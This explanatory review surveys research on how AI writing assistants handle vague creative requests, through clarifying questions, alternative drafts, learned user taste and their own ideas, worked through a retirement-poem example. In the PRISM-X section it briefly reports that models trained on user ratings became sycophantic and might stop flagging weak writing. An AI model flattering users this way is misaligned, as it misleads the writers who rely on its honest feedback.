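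The same method would be harder to use for a poem, because people can compare four icons at a glance but would have to read four poems. An assistant could instead show four opening lines, which would reveal the tone but not whether a joke at the end works. Some participants said the pictures made them aware of preferences they had not considered, such as lighting. The questions helped these users discover what they wanted as well as express it.

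### When people stop answering

A common complaint about this approach is that questions annoy people. Participants in the study by Pranav M R and colleagues could stop after any question, so the number they answered is some evidence of how much questioning people accept. They gave a median of three answers per round. In at least a quarter of rounds they gave one answer or none, and in at least three quarters they gave no more than five.

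Real people stopped much sooner than the simulated impatient user. The researchers set the probability that this user would stop within *b* questions, out of a maximum of *B*, at (*b*/*B*)^1.5. With a limit of 15 questions, only about 19% of simulated users would have stopped by the fifth. An assistant trained on such simulated users may leave an important question until after most real people have stopped.

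People answered fewer questions from the better, trained assistant. The researchers suggest that users stop once they feel they have conveyed enough, but this assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer on average, so people may have found each one more tiring. The study did not measure how much effort participants felt they had made. It paid them by the hour and offered a bonus for good results, which may have kept some of them answering. On the other hand, a person may be more patient about a poem for their own father than about a stranger's photograph.

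The form of a question seems to matter too. People may put up with a mediocre question if answering it takes a second. In the study by Wen and colleagues, 64 people answered 676 picture questions, about 10.6 each, mostly with a single click. That is far more than three, although these participants were working on their own designs and could generate several images along the way. They rated only 53% of the questions as useful, and a few wanted to skip questions or go back.

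Kreminski and Chung worry that badly timed interruptions will make people resent an assistant. They call this the "Clippy effect", after the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office. Patchwork asks another question only when users have added enough new material to the canvas relative to the number of unanswered questions. Activity is an imperfect guide to when to ask, because some users kept editing while stuck and others paused while developing an idea. Timing is easier for a chat assistant, because the user has just sent a request and is waiting for a reply.

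Many people may answer only one or two questions, so the assistant should ask the most valuable one first. For the retirement poem, a good first question would be "What did he do, and what story does everyone tell about him?" The assistant can't guess the answers, and the story may also show whether the family would enjoy a joke.

### Live chat, automated use and corrections

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes a guideline that, in interactive settings, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks for help with a Valentine's card to their husband, the model should ask about the tone and any special memories, and a generic card counts as a violation. The retirement poem is a very similar request.

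In automated use, the default is to avoid questions. In one example, a developer asks the model to translate a short program from Python to JavaScript and output only the code, but doesn't say where the code will run. The model should choose a likely environment and state its choice in a comment inside the code. Asking the developer counts as a violation. A question could do real damage because another program may use the output directly. If a greeting-card website sent the retirement request to a model and printed the response, any question would end up on the card. The site's developer would have to ask about the father's job in a form before calling the model.

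Even in live chat, the guideline recommends that the model usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would cause too much trouble or the task is too ambiguous. It also suggests that, instead of asking a trivial question, the model state an assumption that the user can correct.

The calculation for the poem changes if the user can correct the draft. Suppose the assistant writes a comic poem straight away, and a user who wanted a spare one asks for a correction, which reduces the poem's value by 0.1. With probability 0.6 the draft is right and worth 1, and with probability 0.4 the user gets a corrected poem worth 0.9. The expected value is 0.96, compared with 0.90 from asking first. Writing first also avoids troubling the 60% of users for whom the guess was right. It remains better as long as a correction reduces the value by less than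 0.25.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern in their test on ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct an answer, their method often estimated that asking first had no benefit. Its total number of questions and corrections was lower than when the first answer was final, while the other methods' totals were higher.

Users may not correct a draft that falls short. A person who receives a decent comic poem may accept it without realising that a spare one would have pleased them more, so the result is worth 0.2 instead of 0.9. The case for drafting first is also much weaker when the assistant is missing facts. If it invents the father's job, it will almost always be wrong, and nearly every user would have to read a poem about the wrong career and then explain the mistake, which would take longer than telling the assistant at the start that he drove trains.

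## Showing alternatives so that the user finds out what they want

A user who asks for a poem about their father that is "a bit different" may be able to say at once that he drove trains, but not what "a bit different" means. One explanation is that people often decide what they want by reacting to drafts, so they can't answer the question until they have seen some. If so, the assistant should write several versions, perhaps a comic poem, a spare one and one laid out as a train timetable, and let the user find out which they want.

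*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal, and the user feels it is wrong but can't say why. When the assistant asks what tone they want, they don't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after it too distant. Several turns later, the user realises that they want an essay that reveals something personal but holds back the emotion.

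### How goals form during the work

Researchers who study designers and writers described this process decades ago. Donald Schön called design a "reflective conversation with materials", a phrase that Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026) quote in *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*. A designer draws something, notices an effect they had not planned, and decides what to draw next partly based on it. The sketch records what they have decided and also helps them work out what they want.

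Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, compared detailed records of nine experienced industrial designers at work against a model in which the problem and the solution develop together, and concluded that the model was generally valid. In this model, a partial solution changes the designer's idea of the problem, and the revised problem suggests a different solution. For example, a draft poem laid out as a timetable might make the user realise that the poem has to amuse their father's old workmates, which changes what would count as a good poem.

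The idea of co-evolution has been influential, but Crilly (2021) notes in *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)* that it escaped critical review. A study of design teams, *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, found that co-evolution episodes occurred regularly and that the team leader often started them. One person can therefore prompt another to rethink the problem, as an assistant showing drafts would have to do.

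In 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes gave a similar account of writing. As Kim and colleagues quote them, people "create a hierarchical network of goals". A writer might start with the broad goal of honouring their father without embarrassing him and, by trying out sentences, arrive at the specific goal of ending on the cow.

These theories describe people who make the work themselves. Someone who reads an assistant's drafts does less of the work and may learn less about what they want. In *SketchDynamics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to this, in which 24 people sketched rough storyboards that a model turned into short animations. Eight people used a version that asked clarifying questions. They generally found the questions reasonable and helpful, but some of their intentions became concrete only when they saw the video.

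### Training an assistant on a user with a fixed goal

Developers have tried to train assistants for both situations. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) assumed that the user has a goal but has not fully expressed it. They argued that ordinary training rewards each reply separately, which favours a complete answer now over a question that would lead to a better answer later.

The method scores a reply by how the conversation goes after it. A simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a turn or two. The training program then scores the whole exchange for how well the result matches the goal, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging a model judge found the conversation. A reply that asks a useful question gets no immediate credit but scores well once the simulated user has answered.

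In a test on factual questions, the trained model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked more often when the question was already clear, and answered 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. But the participants first answered brief questions about their topic, so they had begun to work out what they wanted before the assistant asked them anything.

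### Training on a user who has not decided

Kim and colleagues built a simulated user whose wishes become more specific during the conversation. They began with finished works, such as stories posted on a forum for writing prompts. A language model listed the requirements that each work met, rewrote them in broader and broader terms, and arranged them in trees with the broadest at the top. On average, each work had about 27 intents in five or six trees.

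A tree for the retirement poem might run from "takes an unusual form" down through "imitates a workplace document" to "is a mock job advertisement for his replacement". The simulated user starts with only a few broad intents and can discover a more specific one only after discovering the one above it.

The main rule is that the simulated user can state only what it has discovered. Each intent is in one of three states, which limit what the user can say about it:

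| State of "is a mock job advertisement" | What the simulated user can say |
|---|---|
| Undiscovered | The form isn't quite right, but I'm not sure why |
| Emerging | Maybe something they'd pin up at the depot? |
| Discovered | Make it a job advertisement |

A reply reveals an intent if it includes a draft that satisfies the intent or a question that names it. "Should it be a job advertisement?" would count, but "What kind of document?" would not, because the user could not yet answer it. Near misses also count partially. If the intent is a job advertisement and the draft is a timetable, the simulator adds 0.25 to a running total for that intent. Once the total passes a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, the intent moves to the next state. This reflects how people narrow down their preferences by seeing things they don't want.

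The assistant earns a reward for each reply:

reward = intents newly discovered − min(0.001 × tokens above 250, 1)

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A 650-token reply that reveals two intents scores 2 minus a length penalty of 0.4, or 1.6. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a long reply that reveals two intents still scores higher than a short one that reveals none.

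The formula has no term for alternatives, but it can reward several options at some points in a conversation and a single draft at others. When the user is vague, several distinct options are more likely to reveal an intent. Once the user has chosen a direction, a single developed draft can satisfy that choice and bring up the more specific intents below it. In one simulated conversation, the user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who turns out to be the company's chief executive, and was vaguely unhappy with the setting. The original model kept revising small details. The trained model offered three different directions, from which the user discovered that they wanted a cyberpunk setting with stolen technology. The model then combined them in the next draft.

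### What the creative-writing scores show

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, first to imitate conversations built from high-reward replies and then to favour the higher-reward reply in each pair. They then trained Qwen further through conversations with the simulated user.

The table gives the creative-writing results after five turns. "Discovered" is the percentage of intents the user had discovered, excluding those that every model or no model revealed. "Satisfied" is the percentage of the most specific intents that the final text met, according to a model judge.

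| Version | Qwen: discovered | Qwen: satisfied | Llama: discovered | Llama: satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2 | 30.4 | 38.2 | 30.0 |
| Original, prompted to help the user explore | 39.0 | 30.8 | 37.7 | 26.4 |
| CollabLLM | – | – | 37.3 | 28.0 |
| Imitation only | 34.9 | 31.0 | 40.7 | 33.4 |
| Imitation and pairs | 44.0 | 33.4 | 42.4 | 28.4 |
| Imitation, pairs and practice | 45.2 | 33.7 | – | – |

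The best version of Qwen raised the discovery score from 35.2 to 45.2, while a simple instruction in the prompt raised it to 39.0. The best version also wrote about a third less text than the prompted model. Satisfied intents rose much less, from 30.4 to 33.7.

The Llama version with the best discovery score satisfied fewer intents in the final text than the original model (28.4% compared with 30.0%). Helping a user realise that they want a mock job advertisement is a different skill from writing a good one. The user needs a finished poem, so the score for the final text is probably the better guide to whether the assistant served them.

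The models' behaviour helps explain the discovery scores. The original Qwen offered a single draft on every turn in 91% of three-turn sequences. After imitation training alone, it offered options or asked questions on every turn in 43% of sequences, and its discovery score did not improve. The version with the highest score had the most balanced mix of these behaviours.

CollabLLM did no better than the Llama model it was built from. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its training, which taught it to ask clarifying questions. The result is partly due to the test's design, because the simulated user can't answer open questions, so an assistant that asks them will look unhelpful. Kim and colleagues also ran a separate test with CollabLLM's kind of simulated user, who has a fixed goal and can describe it. DiscoverLLM's documents were still closer to the target than those of CollabLLM or the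 original model, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the user being unable to answer open questions.

The simulation also simplifies the theory behind it, because its user starts with a complete set of preferences, taken from a finished story, and only has to recognise them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may construct an intent entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

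### How people responded

Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants. The researchers asked no preparatory questions, so that people would start without fully formed ideas. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original Qwen model and 72% for the prompted version. With about 25 people in each group, the gaps are only one person and three people, so the ratings are weak evidence that the training helped.

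In their comments, people who used the original model said it followed commands reliably but repeated itself and made only minor changes. Some who used DiscoverLLM felt it "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it removed an idea they had asked it to adjust.

The researchers also looked for people who changed their minds, which their simulated user never does. They found a genuine reversal in only four of the 75 conversations, such as a request for free verse followed by a request for rhyme. In sessions this short, wishes mostly seem to become more specific, as the researchers assumed in their simulation. A writer who spends weeks on a story may change their mind more often.

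The study did not include CollabLLM, so it does not show whether people do better with an assistant that shows options or one that asks questions. Both projects also used small models that are much less capable than current assistants, which may already offer more useful drafts and questions without special training.

### Asking compared with showing

Questions can also help people notice what they haven't decided. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that asks about design decisions. Its users made about three times as many decisions as people using Claude Code, a standard coding assistant. They most often said that the questions had made them aware of those decisions. Four participants found some of the questions irrelevant.

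One Aporia user liked being able to "say yes or no to something" instead of coming up with both the question and the answer. A yes-or-no question like this already contains an option, much as a one-line draft does. Giving the user something specific to react to may therefore matter more than whether it comes as a question or a draft.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested which details people can simply state. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask to see examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation.

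Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. A developer therefore can't decide in advance that an assistant should always ask about tone and show examples of form. One user may know they want a villanelle, another may see the appeal when they read one, and a third may need to be told that it is a poem built on two repeated lines. However, choosing a sweater is simpler than choosing a poem because the sweaters already exist.

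The earlier calculation for the retirement poem subtracted 0.1 for asking a question and assumed that the user could answer it. With the same numbers, if the assistant instead writes both a comic poem and a spare one, and we subtract 0.15 for the effort of reading them, the result is worth 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, provided that seeing the drafts shows the user which kind they want.

Let *q* be the probability that the user can answer. A user who can't answer gets the comic poem, the assistant's best guess, which is worth 0.68 on average. Asking is therefore worth:

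*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.68 − 0.1 = 0.58 + 0.32*q*

This exceeds 0.85 only if *q* is greater than about 84%. If *q* is below about 31%, asking is worse than writing the comic poem straight away. Almost every user can say what their father did, so the assistant should ask about that. Far fewer may be able to say what they mean by "different", so the assistant should show them alternatives.

The threshold is lower if seeing the drafts doesn't always let the user decide. If drafts succeed only 85% of the time, as the examples did for sweaters, showing them has a value of about 0.80, and asking is better when *q* is above about 69%. The assistant can also ask first and write both drafts only if the user has no answer. If drafts always succeed, asking first is better than showing both immediately as long as *q* is above about 67%.

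Writing one draft and waiting for a correction is worth 0.96, more than either of the other methods, if everyone who would have preferred a spare poem asks for one. If only half of them ask, it is worth 0.82, slightly less than showing both.

### When alternatives don't help

Showing alternatives takes more of the user's time as the work gets longer. In the poem calculation, it is worse than writing the comic version at once if having to read the drafts reduces the value to the user by more than 0.32. The reduction would be much smaller than that for two four-line poems, but might be larger for two ten-minute speeches. An assistant could show two outlines or two openings instead, but these would give the user less to react to.

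The number of combinations also grows quickly. A poem with five open details and two choices for each has 32 possible versions. If an assistant shows only three, and they differ in several details at once, the user may like one without knowing whether it's because of the form, the length or the joke. The assistant can reduce this problem by varying mainly one detail at a time, as the picture questions did.

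Alternatives that barely differ waste the user's time. Two comic poems would be worth only 0.68 − 0.15 = 0.53, less than a single comic poem. Peng and colleagues point out that a designer makes a variation deliberately to explore a possibility, whereas an image generator's "variation" may only reflect different random noise. Language models have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues report that even when their models offered several options, the options often varied too little to help the simulated users.

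Users also need to notice what each option offers. Saracay and colleagues tested shopping assistants on simulated users who could form some preferences only after seeing examples. The assistants often described products using features the users had already mentioned. When the researchers substituted complete descriptions, the share of preferences that GPT-4.1 mini helped users form rose from 44% to 61%. A short label on a poem, such as "no rhyme, and the joke comes last", might help in the same way, although the study didn't test poems.

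Some users already know what they want. Peng and colleagues say that designers with a clear aim prefer tools that leave them in control over an AI that makes suggestions they didn't ask for. One participant in CollabLLM's study disliked the original model because it "kept coming up with different options". Variety can also get in the way when a form has firm conventions. In tests on news articles, DiscoverLLM varied features that all the articles had to have, and its Llama version uncovered no more of what users wanted than the original model did.

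Polished drafts can make other possibilities harder to imagine. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to comment on AI-generated software interfaces. One said that shadows and rounded edges made an interface look finished, while plain boxes would have made him feel that he could still change it. Another said that after seeing a version, "nothing better comes to mind". Users may therefore learn more about what they want from a few rough lines in each style than from three complete poems.

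## Learning one person's taste

Asking questions and showing drafts both take the user's time on every new piece. Defenders of the fourth view say that an assistant that knows the person doesn't need to ask or guess. Suppose the user who wants the retirement poem has worked with the same assistant for a year. They have cut most of the adjectives from its drafts, usually picked the plainer of two openings, and mentioned that their father drives trains. An assistant that remembered this could write a spare poem about a train driver from the same one-line request.

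In the earlier calculation for this poem, the assistant had to be more than 87.5% sure which kind of poem the user wanted before writing straight away was better than asking. A record of the user's past choices may often make it that sure.

The assistant only has to store a fact such as the father's job, but it has to infer the user's taste from their choices, ratings and edits, because the user may never have described it. Imitating a sample of the user's prose is not enough, because people may like work quite unlike their own.

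### A personal term in the reward model

A basic reward model gives each response one score for everybody. The most direct way to personalise it is to add a term for each user:

score for this user = shared score + personal term

Suppose the assistant has written an ornate draft, A, and a plain draft, B. A scores 0.4 higher than B with pooled readers, so under the Bradley–Terry formula a typical reader picks A 60% of the time. This user has a personal term of −1.0 for ornate prose, which changes the difference to 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so they pick A about 35% of the time. Other features can outweigh this tendency. If A also contains a joke that adds 0.8 for this user, the difference becomes +0.2 and they pick A 55% of the time.

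*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to pictures. A vision model labelled 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood. Few users make enough choices to estimate 512 weights, so the researchers compressed the attributes into 50 dimensions and trained an evaluator to score any image on each one. A user's weight on a dimension is a shared weight, fitted to everyone's choices, plus a personal deviation. The researchers fit the weights to make the recorded choices probable, but subtract a penalty that grows with the square of each deviation.

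The penalty matters most when the user has made few choices. Suppose the user has made one choice, picking a plain draft over an ornate one. Without a penalty, the best-fitting personal term is an infinitely strong dislike of ornate prose. With a penalty of half the term's square, the term is −0.48, and the predicted chance of picking the ornate draft falls only from 60% to 48%. If the user picks the plain draft seven times out of ten, the term is −0.86 with the penalty and −1.25 without it. The system therefore treats a new user as typical at first, and relies more on the user's own choices as they accumulate.

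An image generator starts from random noise, and Bai and colleagues adjust that noise step by step to raise the user's predicted score. The generator stays the same for everyone. A text assistant could do something simpler, such as writing eight drafts and returning the one with the user's highest predicted score.

### Learning from edits

Many people edit an assistant's drafts anyway, so the assistant can learn about their taste without asking extra questions. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) felt that text they had edited matched their personal style better than the original AI draft, which suggests that edits reflect some of a person's taste. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes training a model to write the edited version, to prefer that version to the original, or to produce drafts that need less editing.

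Retraining a model for every user is expensive. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the model unchanged and have it keep written notes on the user's preferences. Their framework is called PRELUDE, and their method works like this:

1. The user asks for a summary or an email.
2. The system finds up to five similar past tasks and retrieves its notes on what the user wanted in them.
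3. A language model combines the notes into one description and follows it when writing the draft.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edits are substantial, the model writes a new note to explain them. Otherwise it keeps the description that worked.

For example, if the user changes "a magnificent journey through wind and storm" to "rain, mostly", the note might read "prefers short, understated phrases". The user can read this note and correct it, which would be much harder with 50 numerical weights.

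Gao and colleagues tested the method on 200 summarization tasks and 200 email-writing tasks, with GPT-4 simulating a user who had hidden preferences. The method reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that such notes were often too generic. In their version, the model tries the task again using its new note, compares the result with what the user wrote, and revises the note until the two match or it reaches a limit. It then splits the note into parts, such as "use alliterations", and drops any part that the user's earlier writing does not support. With a simulated user, this improved writing quality by 33% over the original method.

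They also object to learning from edits, because the assistant's draft influences what the user writes. In their own test, the user writes each text independently. *Reactive Writers* (2026) supports the objection. Its participants edited AI suggestions to preserve their own voice but often kept the underlying framing. An assistant that learned from those edits might learn the writer's taste in wording but wrongly assume that the writer also wanted the framing.

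Tests with real people have been less encouraging than the simulations. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) analysed 30 people who each revised ten summaries for an assigned audience, either children or busy managers. Adding a person's past edits to the prompt as examples brought no significant improvement. A running written description reduced later edits, but all eight people in that group mostly cut sentences, and the researchers saw signs of fatigue. The descriptions also lacked detail. One correctly included that the user had "shortened the summary significantly" but left out the lengths involved, and the model's later summaries were no shorter.

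### Mixing models and choosing in rounds

Another method starts with several copies of a model, each trained towards a different quality. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, made 16 copies for story writing. A user's personal model is a weighted average of what the copies learned:

personal model = w₁ × copy 1 + w₂ × copy 2 + … + w₁₆ × copy 16

The weights add up to 1. Earlier methods needed someone to supply them, but few people could say they want 15% of one quality and 5% of another. Shen and colleagues estimate the weights from choices between pairs of outputs. Before the first choice, every copy gets a weight of 1/16.

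After 100 comparisons, the personal models beat the equal mixture in 64.3% of decided cases. Language models simulated the users' choices, and the same models judged the results. The method avoids training a new model for each person, but it can only blend qualities the developers selected. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes an earlier synthetic test dataset with even less variety. It has two opposing preferences for each of expertise, informativeness and style, which allows only eight possible users.

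Image generators can also collect choices over several rounds. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes data in which users see images from several versions of a prompt in each round and pick one version. The data also include comparisons between the best images from each version, and between the images chosen in consecutive rounds, which indicate whether the images are improving. Five rounds with four versions each would give 30 comparisons within rounds and four between them. The choices a user makes while looking for one image can therefore also train a model to predict their later choices.

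### How well it works for stories and pictures

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant data on creative writing. Sixty readers each saw 100 pairs of 150-word passages and chose one passage from each pair. Most of the passages came from novels, poems and online stories, and some were by language models. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

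The best personal models, trained on 90 of a reader's choices, predicted 75.8% of the remaining ones, compared with 67.7% for the best pooled model. Personal models reached about 70% after 15 choices.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of personalisation. The pooled model was predicting the majority choice of three readers, not any one reader's choices. Chung and colleagues also scored each model on the test pairs after every round of training and reported its best result. A personal test had at most ten pairs, so luck could raise the score considerably. Someone who guessed by flipping coins and kept the best of ten attempts would average about 74% on ten pairs but only 55% on the 200 pairs used for the pooled model. Successive rounds of training are not independent attempts, so the real effect is smaller. But a simpler personal model, whose score was not picked this way, reached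 only about 62%, and a language model using a written profile of the reader's choices scored 61%.

Even at face value, 75.8% accuracy is below the 87.5% needed to justify writing the retirement poem without asking. At 75.8%, an assistant that didn't ask would produce a poem worth 0.81 on average, compared with 0.90 if it asked first. The study also tested only whether models could predict choices, not whether they could write something the reader would like.

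Most of the readers had fairly mild tastes. A few had strong ones, including a reader who cared far more about dialogue than anyone else. Personalisation would probably help these readers most. Some differences in taste are also differences between groups. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two clusters of readers, one mostly general readers and the other mostly critics and experts. An assistant might therefore get part of the benefit of personalisation by learning which group a user resembles.

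Bai and colleagues tested their method for personalising generated pictures on 631 real users. For users with 31 to 60 recorded choices, it predicted new choices with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when it used the same weights for everyone. Its pictures also beat the unpersonalised generator's in 63% of comparisons.

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected 70,000 ratings of pictures from about 200 people for *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. To predict a new user's taste from a few ratings, their system blends the profiles of existing users with similar taste. It predicted which of two pictures a new user would rate higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best pooled model. In a separate study, users preferred pictures optimised for them to pictures optimised for other people. This suggests that the system was responding to individual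 taste, not just making better pictures for everyone.

Evidence on finished writing is weaker. In *Who Owns the Text?*, personalisation had no reliable effect on quality, although people kept slightly more of the AI's text.

### The PRISM-X experiment

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test with real people, but on general conversation. For a dataset called PRISM, 1,500 people had rated replies from AI models in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The topics were their values, controversial issues, their emotional wellbeing and anything else they liked.

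All four models were Llama models. One was generic, and another was trained further on everyone's ratings. A third had similar training plus a short learned code for each participant, and the fourth had a written description of the participant in its prompt.

| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating out of 100 after the conversation, relative to the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.78 |
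| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's ratings. Personalizing the training added only 1.46 points. Similarly, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that personal information barely improved predictions on the original PRISM data.

The poor result for written descriptions is weaker evidence about current assistants, partly because the models tested were small, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The replies based on descriptions were also shorter, and participants tended to prefer longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues accounted for length, the descriptions no longer made a model significantly less likely to be someone's favourite.

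People may want similar things from a conversation about stress, such as specific advice, but disagree more about fiction, so personal training could help more with stories than it did here. It could also teach an assistant to flatter. Both trained models were more sycophantic than the models without this training, and participants rated sycophantic replies higher. If a writer rewards praise for their drafts, the assistant might stop pointing out weak endings.

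### Few choices per person

Critics point out that most people leave too little evidence of their taste to learn from. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices in interactive stories from 8,167 users, an average of only about five each.

Even ten choices can give a misleading picture of a reader's taste. Suppose readers choose between drafts in ten pairs like the ornate and plain pair above. About one in six typical readers would choose the ornate draft four times or fewer, and so seem to dislike ornate prose. About a quarter of readers with the −1.0 term would choose it at least five times, and so seem fairly typical.

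Defenders can reply that the penalty on personal terms limits the damage, because an assistant with little evidence about a user behaves much as it would for anyone else. Shen and colleagues' method also estimates how uncertain each weight is, so an assistant could show two drafts when the evidence is weak and only one when it is strong. This works well if the aim is to ask less often, but the assistant will still have to ask new users.

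### Taste that varies by project and mood

Critics also doubt that taste carries over from one piece of writing to the next. Gao and colleagues gave their simulated user a different preference for each kind of document, such as a playful story for children or bullet points for study notes. Two versions of the assistant kept a single profile for all of them. Compared with an assistant that had learned nothing, these versions increased editing by 20% and 35% for summaries but reduced it by 14% and 21% for emails. A single profile can therefore make an assistant worse when a person's preferences vary widely.

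The full method deals with this by retrieving notes only from similar tasks, which works for someone who writes many emails to colleagues. It helps much less with a retirement poem, because the user has probably never written one. The closest match may be their notes on birthday cards, which could lead to a jokier poem than the occasion calls for. Mood is even harder to account for, since a request may contain no sign of it.

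What people want from an AI assistant in general can stay the same for years. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. But someone whose general preferences are stable can still want a different tone in every poem.

### A profile that returns a writer to past work

A profile describes what a user liked before, but they may now want to try something new. If the assistant has learned that the user prefers plain prose, it will mostly offer plain drafts. The user then has few chances to choose an ornate one, so the assistant gets little evidence if their taste changes.

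Memory systems can make a person's taste harder to learn by retrieving the memories most similar to the current request. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these memories may reflect preferences the user no longer has. In its example, a user asks for a recommendation, and a similarity search finds their general remarks about creativity but misses their recent interest in recording nature.

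Their method scores each memory by how much it raises the probability of the right answer:

score = log P(answer, given request and memory) − log P(answer, given request alone)

A memory that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6 scores log 3, or about 1.1, while one that makes no difference scores zero, even if it is on the same topic. Because the right answer is unknown in real use, the researchers trained a model to predict which memories would help and to use none if none would. With one of the two models they tested, average accuracy over four sets of multiple-choice questions was 84.9%, compared with 65.6% for the best competing memory system.

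A request for a poem has no right answer from which to calculate these scores. A developer could use the draft the user finally accepted, but the old profile may have influenced that draft.

A simpler remedy is to occasionally include a draft that goes against the profile. This would give the user a chance to show that their taste has changed, though they would have one more draft to read. The assistant could also let the user see the profile and switch it off for a project. Kirk and colleagues' participants were more comfortable with this kind of control. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of methods that rely on what users deliberately state or rate at 74.2 on average, and methods that infer preferences from information such as chat history at 52.5. Even with a visible profile, the user would still have to notice that it is making the drafts so similar.

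## Making creative choices of the assistant's own

An assistant that follows a profile of a user's taste produces the kinds of work the user already likes. Defenders of the fifth view think that someone who leaves a request open is often asking for an idea they haven't had. The person who wants a retirement poem that is "a bit different" could write the usual rhymes about golden years without help, so an assistant that returns those rhymes gives them nothing new.

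Some other methods also depend on the assistant having ideas. Three drafts help a user discover what they want only if the drafts differ in interesting ways. A question such as "Would he enjoy a mock job advertisement?" is useful only because the assistant has thought of the advertisement.

The view doesn't fit every open request. Some users leave out details because they need something usable in five minutes, and the usual rhymes would suit them.

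### What a computer partner can contribute

Rezwana and Maher's framework in *Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI* describes how people and computers interact in shared creative work. The computer can generate material, evaluate the user's material or define the concept behind the work. It can also change the work itself in four ways:

| Contribution | What the computer does | In the retirement poem |
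|---|---|---|
| Create new | Adds a new element | Writes a verse spoken by the depot kettle |
| Extend | Adds to an existing element | Gives the cow a second appearance |
| Transform | Turns an element into something else | Rewrites the cow verse as an incident report |
| Refine | Polishes an element | Cuts a word that spoils the rhythm |

Defining the concept has the largest effect on the work. If the assistant proposes writing the whole poem as the railway's last incident report on the father, that idea shapes every line. Rezwana and Maher examined 92 systems built between 1996 and 2021 and found only four that helped define the concept.

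They also distinguish "pleasing" partners, whose contributions are similar to the user's, from "provoking" partners, whose contributions are dissimilar. About 70% of the systems only pleased, 2% only provoked, and 27% could do both. Some designers avoided provocation on purpose. The creators of Tanagra, a tool for designing games, made sure it "does not push its own agenda".

Rezwana and Maher argue that a pleasing partner suits someone who wants to express their own style, while a provoking one suits someone looking for varied ideas. They cite Miura and Hida, who found that collaborators need both similar and dissimilar ideas to make the greatest creative gains. By this argument, an assistant that always stays close to the request fails to provide the dissimilar ideas that the user also needs.

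The count covers what designers built before ChatGPT and doesn't measure whether it helped users. A system can also prompt new ideas without provoking the user. Drawing Apprentice, one of the 92 systems, imitates the user's drawing, and its creators reported that working with it led to novel ideas.

### When the computer takes the initiative

In *Exploring the Design Space of Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity Systems*, Lin, Ehsan and colleagues (2023) tested how much people value a computer's initiative. They asked 185 people to write ten-line stories that began with business and ended with sport. Each participant used two versions of a writing tool, one with every feature and one with some features removed. Participants then chose between the two on seven questions about things like enjoyment and exploring ideas.

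Depending on the question, 65–74% of participants preferred the full version to one without the features that let users start a change. Only 41–56% preferred it to one without the computer's own suggestions and tips, which is no clear preference either way. One participant praised the full version because it "doesn't just write what it wants".

This is weak evidence against contributing. Only 32 people made the second comparison, so the study could have missed a moderate preference. The suggestions were unlikely to surprise anyone, because the tool picked their topics at random from business and sport, the subjects the researchers had already assigned. Participants also had to request each suggestion from a menu, so the tool never added anything uninvited.

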